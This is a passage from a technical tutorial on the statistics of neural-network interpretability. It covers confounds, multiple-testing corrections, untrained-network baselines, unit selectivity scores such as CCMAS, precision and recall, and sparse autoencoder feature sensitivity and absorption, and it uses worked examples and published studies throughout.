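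Counting blank maps as inactivity would have given a gap of 30 points instead of 25. The ten active scans also need closer inspection, because they may include the unit's strongest responses if it is saturated there.

The 95% interval for the difference between the silent rates p_A and p_B is approximately

(p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 · √(p_A(1 − p_A)/200 + p_B(1 − p_B)/200) = 0.25 ± 0.094

or about 16 to 34 points. This assumes that the 400 scans are independent. If each group instead held five nearly identical scans from each of 40 patients, it would contain only about 40 independent observations, and the interval would widen to roughly 4 to 46 points. Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of Nature Neuroscience and suspected it in another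 36%. Counting every position of a convolutional channel as a separate observation is the same mistake, since neighbouring positions receive overlapping parts of the image.

Now suppose that most of group A came from an older scanner that produces lower contrast. Splitting the same 400 scans by contrast could give this:

| Contrast | Silent in A | Silent in B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 128 of 160 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
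| High | 12 of 40 (30%) | 42 of 140 (30%) |
| All scans | 140 of 200 (70%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

Drusen make no difference to the silent rate at either contrast level. The whole 25-point gap comes from group A having more low-contrast scans. If each group had 100 scans at each contrast level, the silent rate would be 55% in both. The interval of 16 to 34 points accounts only for sampling variation, not for this difference in contrast between the groups.

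A bias alone can make a unit depend on contrast in this way. For example, an edge-detecting unit with a bias of −2 and a weighted sum of 3 on some scan has an activation of 1. Halving the contrast halves the weighted sum to 1.5 but doesn't change the bias, so the pre-activation falls to −0.5 and the activation is 0, although the edges are still there.

If the gap had stayed at 25 points within each contrast level, contrast could not have explained it, though another unmatched property still could. The researcher can also test contrast directly by lowering it in B's high-contrast scans and rerunning the network on them.

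### Why averaged saliency maps mislead

People often summarise a group by averaging its saliency maps. But blank maps contribute zeros to the average, so

average map = (share of maps that aren't blank) × (average of the maps that aren't blank)

The first factor reflects how often the unit responds, and the second reflects where in the image it is sensitive. In the example, 25% of A's maps and 55% of B's aren't blank. Suppose the non-blank maps are the same on average in both groups, with a value of 1 at some pixel. The group averages at that pixel are then 0.25 and 0.55. The unit is sensitive to the same place in both groups, but B's average map is more than twice as bright, which looks like a stronger focus on that part of the retina.

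Averaging also blurs location, because drusen appear in different places in different scans. Maps that each highlight a deposit can average to the same diffuse map as maps with no clear focus. A few maps with very large gradients can dominate the average, and if the maps keep their signs, positive and negative entries cancel. Rescaling each map to the same maximum prevents the large gradients from dominating, but it gives the faintest map the same weight as the strongest and is undefined for a blank map.

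It is better to report each group's blank rate and silent rate, then describe location using only the non-blank maps. For scans with drusen, a useful number is the share of a map's total absolute saliency that falls inside the marked deposits. If the deposits cover 5% of the scan and contain 30% of the saliency, the saliency is six times as concentrated there as it would be if spread evenly. The same share should be calculated for other units in the layer on the same scans, because Mahendran and Vedaldi found that maps from deep layers tend to outline the main object whichever unit they are for.

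Leaving out blank maps doesn't remove the contrast problem. In the example, the unit is active on 60 scans in A, 28 of them high-contrast, and on 110 in B, 98 of them high-contrast. A difference in location between the two sets of maps could therefore come from the scanner.

### Testing thousands of units

A test at the 5% level will label a non-selective unit as selective 5% of the time. If a researcher tests 4,096 units and none is selective, about 205 (4,096 × 0.05) will pass. The count would usually fall within about 30 of that if the units were independent, but units in the same layer aren't. If B's images happen to be slightly brighter, hundreds of units may pass together, while another sample may produce hardly any.

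*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without correction for multiple tests, the standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some components of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p < 0.05.

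The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/4,096, or about 0.000012. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The invented drusen unit has a p-value of about 0.0000004, well below the corrected threshold. But contrast explains its entire response difference, so correcting for multiple tests does not remove the need to match the groups on contrast.

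Bonferroni misses many units that really are selective. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i at which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) · q

and accepts the first i units. With q = 5%, if 300 units typically pass, about 15 of them would be false. This guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of dependence. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, covers any dependence by also dividing the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 8.9 for 4,096 units. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses this version to test 6,320 possible connections among 80 neurons, where uncorrected tests at the 5% level would produce about 316 false discoveries.

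A researcher can also measure false positives directly. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding neurons in mice that respond to particular behaviours, uses a fixed threshold for each neuron and behaviour, whereas with a Bonferroni-style correction the same neuron could pass in a small recording and fail in a large one. The study measured the method's false positives by running it on recordings paired with behaviour from the wrong time or the wrong mouse. The equivalent for network units is to split group A randomly into two halves and run the whole procedure on them, so that any unit it finds "selective" is a false positive.

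Permutation tests compare the real difference with differences from shuffled data. The researcher shuffles the group labels among the images K times, recomputes the difference T each time and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as the real one) / (K + 1)

Adding one to both the numerator and denominator of p keeps it above zero, which *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes is necessary for a valid test with a finite number of shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.001. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 4,096 units would take at least 81,919 shuffles. Recording the largest difference among all 4,096 units in each shuffle requires only about a thousand. A unit whose observed difference exceeds 95% of these maxima passes after correction for all 4,096 tests. Each image's activations stay together during the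 shuffle, which preserves the dependence between units.

The shuffle must also preserve the structure of the data. If several scans come from one patient, their labels should move together, and labels should move only among scans of similar contrast when the groups differ in contrast. In the drusen example, shuffling within contrast levels produces differences that average 25 points, so the real difference is typical of shuffled labels.

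### Null distributions derived for a tabular model

Mathematics can sometimes replace shuffling. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) used emergency-department records to examine whether any of the 2,304 neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, responded to a single diagnosis code.

For each neuron and code, they measured the mutual information, which is how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has the code. They then calculated p_tail, the share of neurons with at least as much information about that code, and two scores:

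surprisal = −log(p_tail)
selectivity = surprisal for this code / sum of the neuron's surprisals over all C codes

If neurons have no preferences among codes, each neuron's rank for a code is equally likely to fall anywhere, so with many neurons p_tail is roughly uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that the surprisal is at least t is then the probability that p_tail is at most e^(−t), which is e^(−t). This is an exponential distribution. The share that one of C independent exponential values contributes to their sum has a known distribution, Beta(1, C − 1), which gives

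P(selectivity ≥ s) = (1 − s)^(C − 1)

A selectivity score can't be interpreted without knowing how many codes were compared. With 20 codes, the probability of reaching a selectivity of 0.3 by chance is 0.7¹⁹, or about 0.1%, so more than 50 of the 46,080 pairs of neurons and codes would reach it by chance. With only two codes, the probability of reaching even 0.73 by chance is 27%.

Knauer and Rodner multiplied the smaller of the two scores' p-values by 2NC as a Bonferroni correction, where N is the number of neurons. Surprisal can never pass this test on its own, because even the top-ranked neuron has a p-value of 1/N, which the correction raises to 2C, a value above 1. As they acknowledge, significance effectively depends on selectivity alone.

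They then picked the neuron and code with the best combination of scores for each of four prediction tasks. Two pairs were significant, with selectivities of 0.73 and 0.62 and corrected p-values of 0.000002 and 0.006. The other two pairs, with selectivities of 0.53 and 0.30, were not significant.

These p-values assume that the scores are independent across neurons and across codes. This is doubtful because neurons in a layer share their inputs, and the codes include both broad categories and the narrower ones inside them. Knauer and Rodner list the assumption as a limitation. Shuffling complete sets of codes among patients would avoid it, because it would preserve both kinds of dependence.

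### Untrained networks as a baseline

Shuffling the labels can rule out chance, but a unit might respond differently to two groups even in an untrained network. Baek and colleagues tested this in AlexNets with random weights. They treated each position of each channel in the last convolutional layer as a unit, giving 43,264 units. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each class of non-face images (p < 0.001, uncorrected, 200 images per class).

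On average, 250 units per network passed, or about 0.6%. Multiple testing doesn't explain this, because a two-sided test at the significance level used would favour faces by chance in about 22 units, and requiring a unit to beat several classes lowers that number further.

The group then tested the units on scrambled faces, which contain the same patches in a different arrangement, and on "texform" faces, which keep the texture statistics but lose the overall shape. The units responded much more to intact faces than to either control, and no more to the controls than to other objects. This is evidence that they don't respond only to skin texture or to an isolated part such as an eye. The 200 intact faces in the scrambled comparison appear to be the ones used to select the units, which would inflate the difference, but the units also responded more to four sets of new faces than to non-face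 images.

Besides face-selective units, Baek and colleagues found units selective for 39 of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet, including gazanias (daisy-like flowers). Classes whose images produced tightly clustered responses in the random network tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.59), and the classes with the most units tended to have simple shapes. Random weights thus seem more likely to produce selective units for categories whose members look alike.

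A face-selective unit in a trained network may therefore have been selective before training began, so its selectivity alone isn't evidence that the network learned to represent faces. The untrained units do respond repeatably to something in the images, probably an arrangement of light and dark that faces share. But training hadn't shaped that response, and later layers hadn't learned to use it.

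Counting selective units before and after training is also a poor measure of learning. When Baek and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet with an added class of faces, it had fewer face units than before training, but they were more selective on average. Training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no face class, made the remaining face units less selective than those in the untrained network.

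More recent studies disagree about how robust selective units in untrained networks are. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, found units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in a wide range of trained networks, but none in 20 untrained networks at the same strict threshold. With a looser threshold they found some, but the units' preferences did not hold consistently on new images. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, chose units on one image set and tested them on two others that differed in colour, background and other simple properties. Units from the last stage of eight trained networks kept their preferences, but units from an untrained network and from early layers of trained networks did not. *Contrastive learning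 explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports selective units in an untrained AlexNet, though far fewer than in trained networks.

The disagreement is partly about thresholds and may also be about the test images. The additional sets that Baek and colleagues borrowed or generated contained only faces, so a unit could pass by responding more strongly to those pictures for reasons unrelated to faces. Janini and Cichy used a harder test, with new images of every category. Some untrained units clearly prefer faces to some degree, but it is doubtful that the preference persists when the images are thoroughly changed.

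Studies of units that seem to respond to number show how the selection rule can mislead. Nasr and colleagues (2019) showed 336 images of dots to a network trained on object recognition. They called a unit number-selective if its response varied significantly with the number of dots (p < 0.01) but not significantly with the style of the image, such as dot size and spacing. By this rule, 9.6% of 37,632 units qualified. In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) applied the rule to an untrained network, and 12.8% qualified. With more images, the share in the trained network fell to about 2% and then to zero.

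Zhang and Wu attribute the 3,601 qualifying units to the small number of images relative to units. Ordinary false positives can't explain all of them, because a test at p < 0.01 should produce only about 376. A more likely cause is the second half of the rule, which treats the absence of a significant effect as proof that style doesn't matter. With few images, the test misses small effects of style, so some units qualify that would be rejected with more images. A sounder rule would require the effect of style to be smaller than a stated limit. Even in large samples, though, the current rule doesn't reject every unit. In a network trained to count dots, about 60% of units still qualified with 100 images for each combination of number and style.

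Putting two features in conflict can reveal what training adds. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports number-selective units in both an untrained AlexNet (7.7%) and a trained one (5.7%). Classifiers using each network's activations chose the array with more dots with similar accuracy, 84.5% for the untrained network and 85.4% for the trained one. A second task was to choose the array with the higher proportion of white dots, in pairs where that array had fewer white dots in total. Accuracy was 49.9% for the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6% for the trained one. These results are for the whole layer, but the same design works for a single unit. To test a unit's response to drusen, group A could contain high-contrast scans without drusen and group B low-contrast scans with drusen.

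A formal baseline repeats the entire analysis on many untrained copies of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with 100 random versions of BERT, using the permutation formula with random networks in place of shuffled labels. Simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the trained model much better than chance, but from no layer significantly better than from the random networks. For a single unit, the most selective unit in each random network is a fair comparison, because the researcher also searched the trained network for its best unit. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

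For SAE features, the baseline also requires training a new SAE on the random network's activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge which tokens activated it. In many settings, especially with the larger models, these judgements were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. But the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas the trained networks' features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers.

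## Scoring selectivity and deciding whether a unit is a detector

A selective unit can still miss most of a group or respond to many inputs outside it, so calling it a detector requires measuring both errors. Researchers use many scores for this, and one can be close to its maximum while another is close to zero for the same unit.

### Scores from counts

For many scores, a unit responds to an input if its activation is above a threshold. Each input is then a true positive (TP, in the group and the unit responds), a false positive (FP, outside the group but the unit responds), a false negative (FN, in the group but the unit doesn't respond) or a true negative (TN, outside the group and the unit doesn't respond).

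In the invented drusen example, the unit was active on 110 of 200 scans with drusen and on 60 of 200 scans without. A threshold of zero gives these scores:

| Score | Formula | Drusen unit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.65 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.55 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.70 |
| Informedness | recall + specificity − 1 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.59 |
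| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.42 |

At a threshold of zero, recall, specificity and informedness all follow from the two groups' silent rates. Recall is one minus the target group's silent rate, here 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Specificity is the other group's silent rate, so informedness is the difference between the two silent rates, the same 25 points as before.

Precision also depends on how common the group is. If only 1% of the scans in a clinic show drusen, the same unit still has a recall of 55%, but its precision falls from 65% to 1.8%, because the 30% of drusen-free scans that activate it far outnumber the drusen scans. F1 and IoU fall too. Since F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), F1 and IoU always rank units in the same order, and reporting both gives no extra information.

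Two scores summarise a unit's selectivity across all thresholds. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random input from the group gets a higher activation than a random input from outside it, with ties counting half. An unselective unit has an AUC of 0.5. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is the average precision as the threshold is lowered step by step, with each step weighted by the recall it adds. An unselective unit has an AUPRC about equal to the group's share of the inputs.

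Mutual information measures how much knowing the unit's response reduces uncertainty about the group:

I = Σ p(r, g) · log₂ [p(r, g) / (p(r) · p(g))]

Here r is the response (active or silent, or a finer division into ranges), g is the group, and the sum covers all combinations. The drusen unit scores 0.047 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two groups of equal size. Mutual information doesn't show the direction of an effect, so a unit that drusen suppress can score as high as one they activate.

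None of these scores corrects for the difference in contrast that explained the drusen unit's entire gap.

### Scores from average activations

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a score from neuroscience that needs no threshold. For a convolutional channel, they averaged the activation over all positions in each image and then over all images in each class. The score compares the class with the highest average, μ_max, with the average over all the other classes, μ_rest:

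selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The class selectivity index, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) calls it, is 0 if a unit's average activation is the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates the unit. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) calls it class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) and averages over all images outside the class that activates the unit most, which gives the same result if the classes are equally large. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the name "class selectivity index" for a different measure, calculated from the labels of the images that activate a neuron most.

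The score stays between 0 and 1 as long as activations are never negative. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) meets this condition by reading activations after a ReLU. If activations could be negative, a unit that averages 1 on one class and −0.5 on the rest would score 3.

A unit with a low index can still carry a lot of information about the class. Suppose a unit responds equally to 500 of 1,000 classes and doesn't respond to the other 500. Its index is only 0.33, but its response always shows which half the class belongs to. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and repeated their experiments with mutual information. In their image classifiers, adding batch normalisation lowered class selectivity but raised mutual information.

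Leon scores a neuron by the share of its average activity that falls in each group. Purity is the largest share, and specialisation is one minus the ratio of the shares' entropy to its maximum. With two groups, every active neuron has a purity of at least 0.5, but the average purity was 0.096 in the sign-multiplication network described earlier, where 83.3% of neurons were dead. Dead neurons must therefore have been counted as zero, and leaving them out gives about 0.57. Morcos and colleagues also give dead channels a selectivity of 0, so a layer's average selectivity can change just because units die.

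### Sparsity inflates ratio scores

If a unit is active on only one of 1,000 inputs, every group except that input's own has an average of zero, so μ_rest = 0 and the index is μ_max / μ_max = 1. This holds regardless of what the input shows, how weak the activation is or how the researcher has grouped the inputs. Gale and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated data, in which a unit that responds to one image out of a class of 100 has a CCMAS of 1, and so does a unit that responds strongly to all 100 and to nothing else.

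A second active input doesn't help much. Suppose there are ten groups of 100 inputs, and two inputs in different groups have equal activations while the rest have none. The average is 1/100 of that activation in one active input's group and 1/900 across all the other inputs, so the index is 0.8, the lowest possible score for two equally active inputs.

The problem is not limited to units with one or two responses. If a unit's active responses are equally strong on average inside and outside the group, the index depends only on how often it is active:

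index = (q_in − q_out) / (q_in + q_out)

where q_in and q_out are the shares of inputs that activate the unit inside and outside the group. A unit active on 100% of the group and 5% of other inputs has an index of 0.90. So does a unit active on 0.2% of the group and 0.01% of other inputs, even though it misses 998 of every 1,000 inputs in the group. The formula divides out the overall rate, which is what separates a detector from a unit that hardly ever responds.

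The index can also be too low. In another simulation by Gale and colleagues, a unit responded strongly to every class but slightly more to one. The images that activated it most all came from that class, but its CCMAS was 0.06.

Some newer scores guard against inactive units. *Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (Deshpande, 2026) measures how units in a language network respond to types of names, such as people and places. Its receptor selectivity index is the difference between a unit's highest and lowest average responses to these types, divided by the highest. The paper sets the index to 0 if the highest average is at or below 0.000001, to avoid dividing by zero.

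The cut-off catches units that are practically dead but not rarely active ones. If a unit's only activation is 1, on one input in a group of 100, the group's average is 0.01, which is 10,000 times the cut-off, and the index is 1. Because the index uses the lowest average, a unit that responds equally to three of four name types and never to the fourth also scores 1, whereas the formula from Morcos and colleagues gives it 0.2. A more useful safeguard is to require a minimum number of active inputs, say 50, and report recall next to any ratio score.

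### AlexNet unit fc6.1199

Gale and colleagues examined a real unit, number 1199 in AlexNet's first fully connected layer (fc6), that looks almost perfectly selective by some measures. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, including 1,241 of monarch butterflies.

Of the 60 images that activated the unit most, 59 showed monarchs, and the unit's CCMAS is 0.92. In an earlier study, Zhou and colleagues called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images shared an object, so this unit is a monarch detector by their rule.

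But the 59 images are only 5% of the monarchs. The rest are spread over the unit's whole range of activations, and the unit is silent on 72 of them (5.8%). It is also silent on about 83% of all other images, but there are so many of these that the remaining 17% amount to more than 120,000. Monarchs are therefore only about 1% of the images that activate the unit. The two thresholds give very different scores:

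| | Threshold at zero | Threshold just below the top 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchs above the threshold | 1,169 of 1,241 | 59 of 1,241 |
| Recall | 94% | 5% |
| Precision | about 1% | 98% |
| Informedness | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| IoU | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Including images that don't activate the unit raises its CCMAS considerably. A score of 0.92 means that the average activation is 24 times as high for monarchs as for other images, largely because monarchs activate the unit 5.5 times as often. Among images that activate the unit, the average is only about 4.4 times as high for monarchs, which would give a score of 0.63.

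Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which was 0.82 for this unit. They report a "false alarm rate" above 99% there, but this figure is the share of above-threshold images that are not monarchs, or one minus precision. Their methods section defines the false alarm rate in the usual way, as the share of non-monarchs that activate the unit, and that share can't be above 18% if informedness is 0.82. Even as one minus precision, the reported figure is slightly too high. Recall can't exceed 94% at any threshold above zero, so false positives can make up at most about 98.7% of the images above the threshold.

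The share is this high partly because only one image in 581 in the dataset is a monarch. A detector that found every monarch and responded to 1% of other images would have a precision of only 15%. If half the images were monarchs, unit fc6.1199 would have a precision of 85% at a threshold of zero. Informedness gives recall and specificity equal weight however rare the class is, so choosing a threshold by informedness tends to allow many false positives when the class is rare.

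AUC has the opposite weakness here. The silent rates alone imply an AUC of at least 0.8, meaning that a random monarch image activates the unit more strongly than a random other image at least 80% of the time, with ties counting as half. An AUC this high can look respectable even though 99% of the images that activate the unit show something other than a monarch.

### The measures disagree across whole layers

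The butterfly unit is one of many such cases. Gale and colleagues scored 5,210 units from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and its two hidden fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. Of the 2,239 units scored in fc7, 1,487 (two thirds) would count as highly selective based on a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 (less than 1%) would based on a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images.

The hidden unit with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had a precision of only 0.11 among its top 100 images. CCMAS also often didn't single out one class. In fc7, units scored 0.848 on average for their best class and 0.831 for their second best. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

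A stricter measure is recall at perfect precision, the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from another class does. The highest score in the three layers was 0.08, again for monarchs. That unit had a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.90, but at least one image from another class activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did. No unit scored 1, which would make it a "grandmother cell", a unit whose response perfectly separates one category from everything else. An earlier study had found such units in small recurrent networks trained to remember several words at once.

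The measures were only weakly correlated across units, so a high score on one does not reliably predict a high score on the others. The correlation was 0.38 between precision and CCMAS, 0.15 between precision and maximum informedness, and 0.14 between CCMAS and maximum informedness.

Human judgments of generated images didn't resolve the disagreement. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activated each unit and asked people whether the images had an object in common. For fewer than 5% of units in the last convolutional layer and in fc6, at least 80% of viewers said yes. For one such unit, people saw dogs and the most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

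Gale and colleagues also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in two other image networks. Network Dissection compares a channel's activation map with hand-drawn outlines of objects and calculates their pixel overlap as intersection over union (IoU). It applies the label when the IoU is above 0.04, so the bright region of the map and the object can cover mostly different pixels. Gale and colleagues ran the units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them of buses. One of the two best units in VGG-16, with an IoU of 0.15, was active on 99% of the buses but also on 49% of the other images, and 53 of its top 100 images showed buses. For the highest-scoring unit in a version of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, none of the top 100 images showed a bus.

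This doesn't directly refute Network Dissection, which uses different photographs and measures where in an image a channel responds. A channel that responds to rows of windows could overlap well with buses when they are present and still respond to trains and office blocks, although the label "bus detector" suggests that it wouldn't.

### How good a detector has to be

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but say that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is a matter of terminology. The strictest definition would require perfect recall and specificity. They also consider a middle standard, which requires that some threshold give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. A lower standard might be defensible too, but they think 8% recall at perfect precision is too low for a unit to be called a detector.

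In the middle standard, "more hits than false alarms" could refer to counts or rates. If it refers to counts, precision must be above 50% at a threshold where recall is also above 50%. The butterfly unit fails this at both thresholds in the table, though it might pass at one in between. If it refers to rates, the unit passes easily, because it is active on 94% of monarchs and 17% of other images.

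A hidden unit can reasonably be called a "detector" in a weaker sense, because later layers combine many units and a unit can be useful without identifying a class alone. Activity in unit fc6.1199 multiplies the odds of a monarch by about 5.5. Four such units active together would raise the odds from 1 in 580 to about 3 in 2 if their errors were independent. Real units in a layer share inputs and make related errors, so more would be needed, but none would have to be reliable alone. Gale and colleagues accept that the unit responds to some unknown feature more common in monarchs than in other classes. In an ablation study they cite, removing selective units tended to harm performance most on the corresponding class.

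The weaker sense of "detector" doesn't support every conclusion people draw from the word. Activity in fc6.1199 is evidence for monarchs, but 99% of the images that activate it don't show a monarch, and most monarch images don't activate it to the level of the top 60. Reporting precision and recall at a named threshold avoids the argument about the word.

### Testing the measures themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues asked which measures can distinguish a correct description of a unit from one that is too broad or too narrow. Their example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The dogs and the cat activate it. In the terminology used so far, "animal" has a precision of 1, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but a recall of only 0.5. "Dog" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.67. Only "pet"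 scores 1 on both. IoU alone is enough to identify "pet" as the correct description, with a score of 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

Their paper uses the names precision and recall the other way round from Gale and colleagues. Gale and colleagues treat the unit as a classifier and the labels as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the truth and ask how well a description predicts it, which swaps false positives and false negatives:

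| Quantity | Name when the unit is the classifier | Name in Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activating inputs that belong to the group | Precision | Recall |
| Share of the group that activates the unit | Recall | Precision |
| Chance that a group input has a higher activation than another input | AUC | Inverse AUC |
| Average precision over all thresholds on the activation | AUPRC | Inverse AUPRC |

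F1, IoU and correlation are the same under both conventions.

NeuronEval, the framework from Oikarinen and colleagues, includes two tests. Both start from the best available description of a neuron and the inputs labelled as matching it. The missing labels test removes a random half of those labels, and the extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many. Both changes make the description worse, so a sound measure should give it a lower score. With every measure scaled to run from 0 to 1, passing required a drop of more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The neurons included real units from eight vision and language settings and simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

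Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Correlation is the cosine similarity between the activations and the labels after subtracting the average from each.

The measure that Oikarinen and colleagues call recall failed the extra labels test, as the score didn't drop for any real neuron. It uses only the inputs that activate the neuron, so if all of those already have the label, labelling other inputs can't change the score. Unit fc6.1199 scored 0.98 on this measure. It is popular because people need to label only a unit's top inputs, but it doesn't measure how much of the group the unit misses.

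AUC and the mean difference (average activation on labelled inputs minus average activation on the rest) fail because they barely change when a rarely active unit is mislabelled. Suppose a simulated neuron has an activation of 1 on 0.1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and a concept's labels match it exactly. Doubling the number of labels makes half of them wrong, but the wrong ones cover only 0.1% of the inactive inputs, so AUC, as Oikarinen and colleagues define it, falls from 1 to 0.9995. Removing half the labels instead leaves half the active inputs unlabelled. This raises the average activation of unlabelled inputs from 0 to only 0.0005, so the mean difference also falls from 1 to 0.9995. Both drops are smaller than the 0.001 required to pass. Under either change, F1 falls to 0.67 and IoU to 0.5, however rarely the neuron is active.

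Swapping the roles of unit and label doesn't fix AUC. When the unit is treated as the classifier, AUC passes the extra labels test but fails the missing labels test. The corresponding version of AUPRC passes on real neurons and fails only on simulated neurons that are active on about half of all inputs, so it remains a reasonable choice for a sparse unit.

Most of the failures occur when a concept is rare. For neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passed the extra labels test. The choice of measure matters most for sparse units, which are also the most likely to attract claims of specialisation.

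A good measure can lose its advantage if the inputs are poorly chosen. Many studies save effort by scoring a mixture of a unit's top inputs and random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random inputs, and correlation then failed the extra labels test. Because half of the sample came from inputs that activate the unit, the score became more like precision on the top inputs. Weighting each input to correct for its probability of being sampled can remove this bias.

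Passing is a minimum requirement, since a measure can respond to random label changes and still rank descriptions badly. A second experiment used units with known functions, mostly from final layers, to check whether each measure scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best on average, followed by cosine similarity and AUPRC. One weakness of cosine similarity is that it changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden units may behave differently from final-layer units, so the ranking of measures is less certain than the failures in the first experiment.

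### Interpretable features that miss matching texts

Descriptions of SAE features usually come from the texts that activate a feature most, so low recall is harder to see than high precision. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured something close to recall without needing a description. For each feature, they collected 15 excerpts that activated it and asked a language model to write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

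They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Most features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Interpretability and sensitivity correlated at only 0.24.

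Tian and colleagues checked whether the generated texts had failed to activate features because the language model wrote poor imitations. For a set of highly interpretable features, annotators compared generated and real texts with each feature's real examples, without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 failures "unrelated". Most of the failures therefore seem to be cases where the feature missed a relevant text.

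The 6% figure is still approximate. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so one with a true sensitivity of 70% has about a 15% chance of responding to five or fewer. The study also left out features with fewer than 15 activating excerpts in two million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when their excerpts were shortened. Together these rules removed 79% of features in the largest SAEs, including all the rarest ones. The new texts also imitate known examples, so the test can't show whether a feature misses unusual expressions of the same concept. For example, a feature for harmful requests might respond to every new request phrased like the old ones but miss those phrased politely.

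Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger, from 0.92–0.94 for those with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. The decline also appeared in seven other types of SAE. At a fixed size, SAEs that allowed more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

### Feature absorption

One known cause of missed texts is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. It occurs when one concept includes another, as mathematics includes algebra. If an SAE has a feature for each, both should be active on a text about algebra. But training penalises activity, so the SAE can lower its loss by leaving the mathematics feature off and using the algebra feature to represent both.

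An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by combining two directions in one feature. Suppose the language model represents mathematics and algebra as perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about algebra contains one unit of each. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each direction, their activations add up to 2. If the algebra feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can reconstruct the text's representation equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, combining the directions frees one of the k places for active features.

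The mathematics feature then responds to calculus and geometry but not to algebra. Its top examples are all about mathematics, so its precision looks perfect and a reader would probably label it "mathematics". When the text is about algebra, another feature represents that information instead, so the mathematics feature's inactivity doesn't mean that the text lacks mathematics or that the language model failed to represent it.

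When absorption causes a feature to fail to activate, the texts it misses cluster in a subtopic, and the same narrower feature is active on most of them. The narrower feature's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction, also overlaps with the broader feature's. If counting either feature as a response restores recall, the pair may detect mathematics reliably even though neither feature does so alone.

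## Whether sparser units are more specialised
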